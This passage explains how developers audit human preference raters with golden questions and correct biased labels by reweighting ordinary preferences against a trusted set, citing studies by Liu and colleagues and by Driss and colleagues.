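Developers can also check raters by inserting questions with known answers into the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that good check questions have a nearly certain answer and look like every other question. A nearly certain answer makes guessing easier to detect. If careful raters split 95 to 5 on a pair, they give the expected answer 95% of the time, while a guesser gives it 50% of the time. If they split 60 to 40, the gap is only ten points, and telling a careful rater from a guesser takes at least twenty times as many questions. In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that these questions revealed paid workers' behaviour better than standard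 survey checks.

These audits use a reward model to choose the questions, which works well for finding careless raters but can miss biased ones. If the model tends to score long answers higher, the longer answer will also be the better one in many of the pairs it is most confident about, so a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. The audits need some pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better, and trusted judges have to choose those pairs.

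**Using trusted labels in training.** If the audit finds a bias, more trusted labels can help correct it. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) give every ordinary label a weight. They calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's loss on a trusted set, then adjust the weights to reduce that loss. The ordinary labels were 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a chatbot-comparison site where several of the researchers work. The trusted labels covered science, mathematics and coding, and came from qualified reviewers or automatic checks. The researchers used 6,796 of them to set the weights and kept another 6,796 for testing.

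The weighting reduced the loss on the test labels by 15%, to 0.578, while the best method that only discarded labels reached 0.619. These figures imply a loss of about 0.68 without weighting, barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives each answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. So in this test, a small reward model learned little from 155,577 ordinary preferences about which technical answers were right, at least as measured by the loss. The weights can favour technical questions as well as reliable labels, and the test doesn't separate how much each effect contributed to the improvement. But the trusted labels came from a different source than the ordinary ones, so a model that learned a preference peculiar to Arena's users would have scored worse. Driss and colleagues also used different labels to set the weights and to test the result. A developer who trains on the audit's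 trusted labels needs a new set to repeat the audit.
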